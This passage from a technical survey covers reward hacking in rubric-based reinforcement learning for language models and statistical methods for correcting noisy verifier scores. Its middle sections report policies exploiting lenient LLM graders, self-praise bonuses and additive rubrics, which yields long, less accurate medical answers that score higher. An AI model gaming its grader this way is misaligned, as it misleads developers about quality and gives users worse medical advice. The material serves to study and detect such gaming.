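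Gupta and Joshi summarize the predictor as conditional advantage times initial frequency. The product identifies the most dangerous kind of trigger, one that is both common and associated with wrong answers. But it doesn't rank the outcomes correctly. Its values for the four phrases are 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, and the best and worst results have neighboring values. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, which fits their data better.

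The prediction has limited practical use. To calculate conditional advantage, a developer needs to know the trigger and have true verdicts for a sample of responses, so the calculation can't reveal an error that nobody has noticed. How often the trigger appears also depends on the model. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" in this task, so the error did it no harm.

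A related pattern appears when a language model grades the responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a policy a bonus whenever its response had a certain superficial feature, such as a particular tone or self-praise. They tested four features on medical questions from HealthBench and four on other kinds of instructions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between updates 68 and 478.

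Features that accompanied good responses early in training generally spread sooner. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if a feature is more common in good responses than in bad ones. Exploitation began by update 116 in the three settings with a ratio above 0.9, and after update 450 in the two with a ratio below 0.6. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the result agrees with the arithmetic experiments.

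Exploitation that began later did not necessarily do less damage. Without any bonus, training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, which the policy began to exploit at update 460, the score fell to 36.1. A developer who stopped a trial run at update 400 would have seen no sign of exploitation. The two settings that showed no exploitation might also have shown it with longer training.

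### A medical policy finds its grader's weak points

Researchers planted the errors in the experiments above, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the errors that language models make on their own when they grade medical responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. The verifier decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. One run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference standard and had no influence on training.

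Before training, the weak verifier gave credit that the panel's majority would have refused in 10.3% of its judgments, compared with 4.8% for the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues call these false positive rates, but they are shares of all judgments, whereas a false positive rate usually counts only judgments about unmet criteria. The panel considered about a quarter of the criteria met in the starting model's responses to the test prompts. If the same share was met in the judgments behind these figures, the usual false positive rates were roughly 14% and 6%.

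Every 25 updates, the researchers identified the criteria that had newly earned credit since the previous check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65%, the increase Gupta and Joshi cite. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points under the weak verifier, so using a larger policy did not prevent it.

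This measure could rise even if the verifier's error rates were constant, because once a policy stops making real progress, a larger share of its new credits are mistakes. But the rewards provide separate evidence that the error rates changed. Under the weak verifier, the panel's average score peaked at 0.379 at update 250 and fell to 0.360 by update 450, while the verifier's own score kept rising. If $c$ is flat or falling and the acceptance rate still goes up, the error rates must have changed.

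A test outside the training data gave a similar result. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, the policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 21.4 to 29.3 by update 200, then fell to 27.7 by update 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9 at update 350 and ended at 31.6. Each result comes from a single run.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits from their medical and science runs into three kinds. One criterion in their data requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table gives invented examples of how a verifier could wrongly give credit for this criterion.

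| Kind of failure | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | It mentions the increase in plasma but not the dilution |
| The verifier infers something the response doesn't state | 34.6% | It mentions mild anemia in pregnancy and gives no cause |
| The response covers the topic but not the specific claim | 29.4% | It notes that pregnancy changes the blood |

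The proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers. The policy was apparently producing more responses that exploited the same leniency, rather than finding new exploits. Across the two fields, the weak verifier gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one. Before training, its share of false positives had been only about three times as high. The two figures use slightly different definitions, but the comparison suggests that an audit before training would have underestimated the difference between the verifiers.

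The panel is itself made of models, and its accuracy limits what these results can show. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 judgments. The panel members matched the experts about as well as the strong verifier did, with F1 scores of 79.7 to 80.9 against 80.2, while the weak verifier scored 76.3. The panel and the strong verifier agreed on 92% of criteria, so they probably share many mistakes, and the 15% to 21% leaves out any credit that both gave wrongly. The contrast with the weak verifier is more reliable because that verifier also matched the experts less well.

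The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs neither a panel nor experts. They have the policy write responses while it can see the rubric, then measure the gap between how probable it finds those responses with the rubric and without it. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. Under the weak verifiers, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score, while nothing in the training reward indicated a problem. Because the method depends on the rubric, it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

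### When the rubric omits what matters

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the verifier applies perfectly. If a rubric gives points for ten facts and takes none away for false statements, a response with all ten facts and five falsehoods gets full marks. The verifier judges every criterion correctly, so a two-by-two table of its judgments shows no errors, and a better verifier wouldn't help.

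To separate this problem from verifier error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting model with the final model from the strong-verifier run. The panel preferred the final model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the final model was 1.07 points better on completeness, but 0.85 worse on factual correctness and 2.91 worse on conciseness. Its responses were nearly three times as long as the starting model's.

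The weighting of the rubrics may plausibly explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind of criteria and slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't train a policy on more balanced rubrics.

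The comparison without rubrics isn't neutral either. Its instructions told the judges to score a long response with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one, and listed conciseness as one of five qualities. Someone who valued completeness more might have preferred the trained model more often. The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the judges preferred the starting model in 57% of cases with a clear winner. But the loss of factual accuracy is hard to explain as a difference in preferences.

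*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal with different models and a different judge. It measures coverage, the HealthBench score on criteria written for each question, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

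The study attributes much of the damage to adding up the criteria. On a rubric with 30 equal criteria, a response that misses the need to send a patient to the emergency room loses one-thirtieth of the reward, and it can make up for that by mentioning one more minor item. A test on the untrained model's responses to 300 medical cases confirmed this. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3.

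One remedy is to group related criteria and give credit only if the response meets all of them. The researchers tested this with the original wording and with a version that rewrote each group and added a condition for failing it, such as delaying urgent care.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
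| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria added up with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the responses and changing the weights made almost no difference. A penalty for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. Changing how the criteria were combined helped, so adding them up was part of the cause. But even the best version recovered only about two-fifths of the loss. The groups' scores are still added together, so a policy can still gain by adding material. Its responses remained about three times as long as the untrained model's.

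The effect also depends on the task. When the criteria were added up, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing, for reasons the study doesn't establish. In medicine, the training data don't seem to be the problem. When the researchers trained the model to imitate example responses from the same collection, without a reward, appropriateness rose to 66.3, although its score on the MedQA exam questions fell by 5.7 points.

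## Correcting scores and training updates for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's sensitivity and specificity can try to correct both the policy's score and the rewards that train it, using the same algebra. The corrected score can be accurate if the error rates hold for the responses being scored. Correcting the rewards achieves less with GRPO, because comparing responses within a group cancels most of the correction.

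### From the acceptance rate to the true share

Suppose a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 70% of a policy's responses. As before, the acceptance rate $p$ is the false positive rate plus $c$ times J:

$$p = (1-Sp) + Jc$$

Solving for $c$ gives the estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

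$$\hat{c} = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{J}$$

Here that is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, so about 67% of the responses are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error rates to show that the raw acceptance rate is too high when fewer than 75% of responses are correct and too low when more are. For example, a policy that is right 20% of the time would have an acceptance rate of 42%. At 75%, the false positives and false negatives cancel.

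The correction has a cost in precision. When $c$ rises by one percentage point, the acceptance rate rises by only J points, here 0.6. Working back from the acceptance rate to $c$ means dividing by J, and this also magnifies any error in the acceptance rate or in the measured sensitivity and specificity. The standard error therefore grows as 1/J and the variance as 1/J²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{c}) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-c)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{c^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

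Suppose the verifier has scored $n$ responses from the policy, and an expert has labeled $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect responses to measure the verifier's error rates. With 2,000 scored responses and 200 labeled ones, two-thirds of the labeled ones correct, the 95% interval around the corrected accuracy estimate of 67% runs from 58% to 76%. If the sensitivity were 0.75 and the specificity 0.55, $J$ would be $0.75 + 0.55 - 1 = 0.3$, and the interval would run from about 45% to 89%.

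Correcting can make an estimate worse. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that epidemiologists have known about this risk since at least 2003. In the first example, the raw rate of 70% is only 3 points too high, while the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.6 points. For the policy that is right 20% of the time, however, the raw rate is off by 22 points, so the correction is clearly worthwhile.

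### Labeling the policy's own responses

Prediction-powered inference corrects the verifier's acceptance rate without dividing by J. An expert labels a random sample of responses from the policy under evaluation, and the developer calculates the verifier's acceptance rate on that sample minus the expert's. The developer then subtracts this difference from the verifier's overall acceptance rate to get the estimate. If the verifier accepts 140 of 200 sampled responses and the expert accepts 133, the verifier's rate is 3.5 points too high. If its overall acceptance rate is also 70%, the estimate is 66.5%.

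A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the verifier counts:

$$\hat{c} = \hat{c}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{labeled}})$$

Here $\hat{c}_{\text{labeled}}$ is the share of the sample that the expert approved, and the two values of $p$ are the verifier's acceptance rates on the unlabeled responses and on the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the verifier. The value of λ that minimizes the variance shrinks toward 0 as J does, so a useless verifier does not make the estimate worse.

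Formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give these standard errors, in percentage points, for the example with 2,000 unlabeled and 200 labeled responses.

| Method | J = 0.6 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| PPI++ | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in this setting. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one based on the expert's labels alone, because it uses those labels only to measure the verifier's error rates and not to count how many of the labeled responses were correct. When J is 0.6, the verifier's 2,000 verdicts improve the PPI++ estimate only about as much as 100 extra expert labels would. When J is 0.3, they improve it less than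 20 extra labels would.

Rogan-Gladen is suitable when the labeled responses come from a different policy than the one being scored. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the labeled responses have a different share of correct answers, as long as the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. Prediction-powered inference becomes inaccurate in that case. Suppose the labels come from an earlier policy that was right 30% of the time. The same verifier would have accepted 48% of its responses, which is 18 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 18 points from the new policy's 70% acceptance rate and give 52% instead of the correct 67%. A developer who wants to avoid labeling each new policy's responses therefore has to use Rogan-Gladen and assume that the verifier's error rates are the same for every policy.

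### One calibration for two models

Fiedler tested this assumption by having two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judge's error rates and the rest to test the estimates.

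On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.382 for Qwen's responses but only 0.094 for Gemma's. Most of the difference came from sensitivity, because the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses and 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, at 76.6% against 71.8%.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +4.8 | |
| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
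| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

Borrowing Qwen's error rates turned a small lead into a large deficit, with an interval that gives no hint of trouble. If a developer corrects model A's score with error rates measured on model B, the resulting bias is

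$$\text{bias} = \frac{c_A\,(Se_A - Se_B) - (1-c_A)(Sp_A - Sp_B)}{J_B}$$

For Gemma this comes to −46 points, most of the estimate's 52-point shortfall. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead threefold. When J is this low, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labeled questions, and Gemma probably did unusually well on those by chance.

A shared correction can give the wrong difference between two models even when the judge's J is similar for both. On math questions, the models were practically tied and the difference in J could have been chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. On law questions, the judge's J was low for both models, at 0.142 and 0.184. It accepted 72% of Gemma's responses when 33% were correct, and 70% of Qwen's when 31% were. Both raw rates were about 39 points too high, so the difference between them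 was almost exactly right.

These judges had no reference answers, so their J is probably lower than that of a verifier with a good answer key. Each subject also has only one split of the questions. But the formula for the bias applies to any verifier, and it matters as much for successive versions of one policy in training as for models from two companies.

Suppose a developer measures a verifier's sensitivity as 0.9 and its specificity as 0.7 on answers from the starting policy. The policy is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 54% of its answers. After some training the policy is still right 40% of the time, but its mistakes have become more convincing, so the specificity has dropped to 0.5 and the acceptance rate has risen to 66%. Correcting that rate with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.66 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 60%. The raw score has risen by 12 points and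 the corrected score by 20, even though the policy is no more accurate than before.

To check whether the old error rates still hold, the developer has to label some of the later policy's responses. As Fiedler notes, this reduces the amount of labeling that sharing saves. PPI++ can use the new labels directly. With 200 labels per version, it can detect a change in accuracy of roughly 8 points, and fewer may be enough if both versions answer the same questions.

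### The same algebra in the training update

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to correct the rewards. The backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - (1-Sp)}{J}$$

El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula, adapted from research on training classifiers with mislabeled data. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, an acceptance becomes a reward of 1.17 and a rejection becomes −0.5. On average, a correct response then earns 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 and an incorrect one earns 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. If the verifier accepts 70% of the responses, the average corrected reward is 0.67, which equals the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

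The correction is right only on average. Each incorrect response that the verifier accepts still receives a reward of 1.17, and rewards vary more as J shrinks. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.55, an accepted response receives 5.5 and a rejected one receives −4.5.

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It reweights the responses so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. The simplest way is to subtract the sensitivity from the reward, which gives +0.1 for an acceptance and −0.9 for a rejection in the example. A correct response then averages 0 and an incorrect one averages −J, or −0.6, so the policy learns by making incorrect responses less likely. This correction doesn't divide by J, which helps explain why Cai and colleagues found that it stayed stable under heavier noise.

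### What comparison within a group cancels

If the error rates are constant, both corrections only shift every reward by the same amount and, in the backward version, scale it by 1/J. GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group's mean and the scaling when it divides by the standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, the advantages are +1.73 for the accepted responses and −0.58 for the rejected ones, with or without the backward correction. El Mansouri and colleagues show that no correction of this form changes the advantages, except that their signs flip if J is negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by applying their corrections after this normalization.

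In the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the stretch remains, so every advantage becomes 1/J times as large. This has much the same effect as a higher learning rate, and it also increases the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for leaving the starting model. In the earlier formula for the final accuracy under a penalty, the correction replaces $e^{J/\beta}$ with $e^{1/\beta}$. With a J of 0.4 and a β of 0.25, a policy that starts at 20% correct would settle at 93% instead of 55%.

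That is an improvement, but lowering β from 0.25 to 0.1 without any correction has the same effect. A developer who knows J can work out how far to adjust the penalty, but gains no new information about which responses are correct.

For standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also change the normalization. They subtract the variance due to verifier errors to estimate the standard deviation that a perfect verifier's rewards would have, then divide by that estimate. This restores the extra weight that GRPO gives to the few remaining mistakes late in training. In a small group the estimate is unreliable and can even imply a negative variance, so they impose a minimum.

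### Gains in practice

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction on grade-school math problems, using two existing reward models (networks trained to score answers) as verifiers. The table shows accuracy in percent after training without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Policy | Verifier | Verifier's J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
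| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5 | 59.2 |

On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. In another set of runs, the researchers applied the backward correction with GRPO's usual normalization. Their own proof shows that the correction has no effect in this case, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one verifier and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The advantages should have been identical with and without the correction, so the 3.7-point drop more likely reflects variation between runs or a detail of the software, although the researchers interpret it as evidence that the normalization needs adjusting too. Only the two gains for Llama in the table exceed 3.7 points. With artificial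 errors, the corrected Llama model also beat the one trained on error-free rewards, by 71.0% to 65.7%, even though the correction can at best reproduce an error-free signal. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularization.

Their error rates also come from artificial mistakes. They set aside a fifth of the training problems, changed numbers in half of the correct answers, and counted how often the verifier accepted the altered answers. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than altered numbers. This matters less for training than for correcting a score, because a wrong estimate of J only changes the size of the training steps.

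Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training instead. A rule-based checker grades every response, and a small language model rechecks some of the rejections (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). Suppose the checker accepts 30 of 100 responses, and the researchers estimate from the rechecked sample that 10 of the 70 rejected ones are correct. If all 30 accepted responses are also correct, the checker has rejected 10 of 40 correct responses, a false negative rate of 25%. Assuming that every accepted response is correct is reasonable for a strict checker of math answers. On one set of math problems, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the incorrect ones.

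When the researchers made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the plain rule-based reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a simpler method, TinyV, that sends rejected responses to a small language model and changes the reward if the model classifies them as correct. TinyV achieved a similar gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points. The studies aren't directly comparable, but unlike an error rate, rechecking can identify which responses deserved a reward.

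### When error rates differ by question

A developer who knows the error rates for each question can also correct for differences between questions. *CleanRM*, a 2026 method for training reward models, derives the same kind of correction with error rates that depend on the input. Without division by the standard deviation, a question with a J of 0.3 normally moves the policy a third as much as an equally difficult one with a J of 0.9. Dividing each reward by its question's J makes the two effects equal, but it also makes updates noisier on questions that the verifier grades badly.

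*CleanRM* assumes that J is positive for every input, but many wrong answer keys violate this assumption. Correcting with a single average J fails on these too. The earlier verifier, which marked right answers wrong and wrong answers right on one question in ten, has an average J of 0.8, so the backward correction multiplies every update by 1.25, including those that teach the wrong answer.

The backward correction can fail on a mislabeled question even when the error rates are exact. In the kidney example with 21.5 in the key, the specificity was 0.5 and J was −0.5, so the correction turns an acceptance into −1 and a rejection into +1. The two correct responses now earn +1, as do the three with mistakes other than 21.5. The incorrect responses average 0, as the formula guarantees, but the update favors any answer except 21.5. The correction assumes that the verifier is equally likely to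 accept every incorrect response, but a verifier with a wrong key accepts only the responses that match the key.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong labels of this kind. They trained on math problems, half of them labeled with one of the model's own wrong answers, and gave the correction the true error rates, which a developer would not normally have. The correction did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. Four other modifications of GRPO, including different clipping rules and ways of choosing which groups to train on, did no better, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on correct labels.

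Models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower on the database questions than models trained on the repaired examples. One large model, GPT-OSS-120B, did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

### When the calibration labels are wrong

All these methods treat the expert's labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and leave disagreement among experts to future work. If the expert makes mistakes, the corrected score estimates how many responses the expert would approve, which can differ from how many are correct.

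In the earlier audit of 2,000 responses, half were correct, but the verifier accepted 52.5% and the reviewer approved 55%. Measured against the reviewer, the verifier has an apparent sensitivity of 0.795 and an apparent specificity of 0.806, so the Rogan-Gladen estimate is (0.525 + 0.806 − 1) ÷ 0.601, or 55%. Prediction-powered inference also gives 55%, because it adds the 2.5-point gap between the reviewer's and verifier's rates to the verifier's 52.5%. More labels from the same reviewer would only narrow the interval around 55%, not move it toward the true 50%.

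If the reviewer's own error rates are known, a second correction recovers the true share of correct responses. Her sensitivity is 0.9 and her specificity is 0.8, so her J is 0.7 and the true share is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.7, or 50%. Dividing by a second J widens the interval again, and measuring her error rates requires a better reference.

How much the reviewer's mistakes harm the training update depends on how they relate to the verifier's. When the two are independent, as in this example, the backward correction with the apparent error rates makes the average gap between correct and incorrect responses 0.85 ÷ 0.601, or 1.41, instead of 1. The update still points in the right direction but is too large. If the verifier always gives the same verdict as the reviewer, the calibration data show no verifier errors. Its apparent sensitivity and specificity are then both 1, so the formula leaves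 every reward unchanged and the policy trains on all of the reviewer's mistakes.

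## Bounding the harm when error rates are uncertain

Correcting a score requires the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, which often aren't known reliably. But a developer may know that the reviewer is wrong at most, say, one time in ten, which is enough to calculate a range that must contain the true value. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but may exclude the true value if they are wrong.

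### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose a verifier agrees with a reviewer on 90% of responses, and the reviewer is wrong about 10%. If all her mistakes fall among the disagreements, the verifier was right every time and its accuracy is 100%. If they all fall among the agreements, the verifier made the same mistakes and was also wrong in every disagreement, so its accuracy is 80%. In general, if the reference is wrong on at most a share $e$ of cases,

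$$\text{agreement} - e \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{agreement} + e$$

This is arithmetic and requires no assumption about how the two sets of mistakes are related. It also holds for a policy's score against an answer key. If a quarter of the key's answers are wrong, which is plausible for the original MedCalc-Bench, a policy that matches 70% of the key could be right on anywhere from 45% to 95% of the questions. A comparison of two policies can be off by as much as $2e$, because one might match every wrong answer in the key while the other answers those questions correctly.

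If the verifier's errors were independent of the reference's, the range would narrow to a single number. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) gives an example in which a test agrees with the reference 90% of the time and the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Applied to 1,000 responses, half of them correct, the example produces the counts in the first column below. With independent errors, correcting for the known error rates would give the verifier a sensitivity and specificity of exactly 1, but without that assumption the same counts also fit a much worse verifier.

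| | Responses | If the verifier is perfect | If it repeats all the reviewer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 450 | 450 correct | 400 correct, 50 incorrect |
| Only the verifier accepts | 50 | 50 correct | 50 incorrect |
| Only the reviewer accepts | 50 | 50 incorrect | 50 correct |
| Both reject | 450 | 450 incorrect | 400 incorrect, 50 correct |

The verifier is right about all 1,000 responses in one case and about 800 in the other. Conditional independence describes what happens once the true verdict is fixed, and the data don't include the true verdicts. A million more responses would produce the same proportions, so we still couldn't tell which case holds.

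### The smallest range the data allow

Economists call this situation partial identification, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a set of values but not to a single one. In *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference*, Emerson, Waikar and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to medical tests while looking for a way to evaluate a marker of acute kidney injury. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reviewed correction methods in 2019, and the 2018 method was the only one that gave an upper and a lower bound instead of a single value. Obradović then proved how small the range can be when the reference's error rates are known but the dependence between the errors is not.

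In the earlier audit of 2,000 responses, for example, the reviewer's sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.8 imply that she approved 900 correct and 200 incorrect responses, and rejected 100 correct and 800 incorrect ones. The verifier accepted 875 of the responses she approved. At most 200 of those can be incorrect, so between 675 and 875 are correct. It also accepted 175 that she rejected, of which at most 100 are correct. The verifier therefore accepted between 675 and 975 of the 1,000 correct responses, which puts its sensitivity between 0.675 and 0.975.

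The same steps put the verifier's specificity between 0.625 and 0.925. Sensitivity and specificity can't vary separately, because the verifier accepted 1,050 responses in total, and each additional correct response among them means one fewer incorrect one. In this audit the specificity is always 0.05 below the sensitivity, so Youden's J lies between 0.30 and 0.90. The true value in the example was 0.85. Even the lowest possible value is positive, so the verifier accepts correct responses at a higher rate than incorrect ones.

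The line matters when the developer corrects a score. Suppose the same verifier, with unchanged error rates, accepts 70% of a new policy's responses. The pairs of error rates on the line imply that between 69% and 100% of the responses are correct. If the developer let each error rate vary independently within its range, the lower limit would drop to 54%, based on a pair that the audit rules out.

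An assumption about how the two tests' errors are related can narrow the range. Obradović formalizes the "tendency to wrongly agree", an assumption that medical researchers had used loosely. Under this assumption, when the reference is wrong about a patient, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the mistake as to avoid it. In the example with 90% agreement, this lowers the upper limit for sensitivity and specificity from 1 to 0.9. The assumption is reasonable when both tests use swabs from the same place, because if an infected patient's swab picks up no virus, both tests will miss the infection. It would be wrong for the audit of 2,000 responses, where it would cap the verifier's sensitivity at 0.825 although the true value was 0.95.

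These ranges can be narrow enough to be useful. In the final results of the study behind its US emergency authorization, the rapid COVID-19 test BinaxNOW appeared to miss 15.4% of infections, if the laboratory PCR test is treated as perfect. Obradović assumed instead that PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives, and calculated that BinaxNOW missed between 20% and 23.9%, a range entirely above the apparent rate. Very few patients tested positive on BinaxNOW and negative on PCR, so the rapid test can't have caught many of the infections that PCR missed.

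When the reference's error rates are uncertain, the developer repeats the calculation for every plausible pair of rates and keeps all the results. Obradović suggests getting the plausible pairs from accumulated experience with the reference, or from methods such as Hui and Walter's that need no perfect test. The latter partly defeats the purpose, because Hui and Walter's method assumes independent errors to estimate the rates.

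When the range of possible error rates is wide, a verdict may not show whether a response is more or less likely to be correct than before. Suppose half of the responses are correct, the reviewer misjudges a quarter of each kind, and the verifier agrees with her 70% of the time. If the verifier accepts a response, the chance that it is correct goes from 50% to somewhere between 45% and 95%. If it rejects the response, the chance is between 5% and 55%. Either verdict replaces a known chance with a range that contains it. Ziegler (2020), in *Binary Classification Tests, Imperfect Standards, and Ambiguous Information*, calls this dilation and constructs data for a rapid COVID-19 test that produces it despite meeting the World Health Organization's minimum requirements. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) applies the idea to clinical decision-making. In the verifier example, J could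 be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.9, so the developer can't tell whether training on the verifier's rewards would make the policy better or worse.

### The true gain from training

A developer usually cares less about the verifier's accuracy than about how much the policy improved. The two-by-two table gives an exact answer. The correct responses are the accepted ones, minus those the verifier wrongly accepted, plus those it wrongly rejected. Taking the difference between the policy after and before training,

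$$\Delta c = \Delta p - \Delta W + \Delta M$$

Here $p$ is the acceptance rate, $W$ is the share of all responses that the verifier wrongly accepts, and $M$ is the share that it wrongly rejects. The true gain equals the measured gain, minus the rise in $W$, plus the rise in $M$.

In the table at the start, the verifier accepted 260 of 1,000 responses, 80 of them wrongly, and wrongly rejected 20, so 200 responses were correct. Suppose that after training it accepts 600 of 1,000, 250 of them wrongly, and wrongly rejects 30. The acceptance rate has risen by 34 points, wrong acceptances by 17 and wrong rejections by 1, so the true gain in correct responses is 34 − 17 + 1 = 18 points.

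The identity is bookkeeping and can't fail. It holds when error rates drift during training, when errors depend on the question, and when the policy exploits them. But nobody observes $W$ and $M$ directly. Estimating both from a labeled sample of each policy's responses leads back to prediction-powered inference. For a guarantee, a developer can take the worst case. Neither share can be negative, so

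$$\Delta c \;\ge\; \Delta p - W_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}$$

We can therefore prove that training helped by showing that the verifier wrongly accepts few of the final policy's responses and wrongly rejects few of the starting policy's responses.

### What a random audit can guarantee

Suppose an expert checks $n$ randomly chosen responses and finds no errors. If the true error rate were $r$, the chance of finding none would be $(1-r)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly $3/n$, the value of $r$ at which that chance falls to 5%.

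| Errors found | Responses checked | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5% |
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 300 | 3.5% |

After finding no errors in 100 decisions by the GPT-5 judge, Zhu and Kang used this rule to put its error rate at no more than 3%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the same logic to a regulator's test, which an algorithm passes only if it makes no mistakes on a set of positive cases. Its example is software that estimates whether a person is below a legal age limit.

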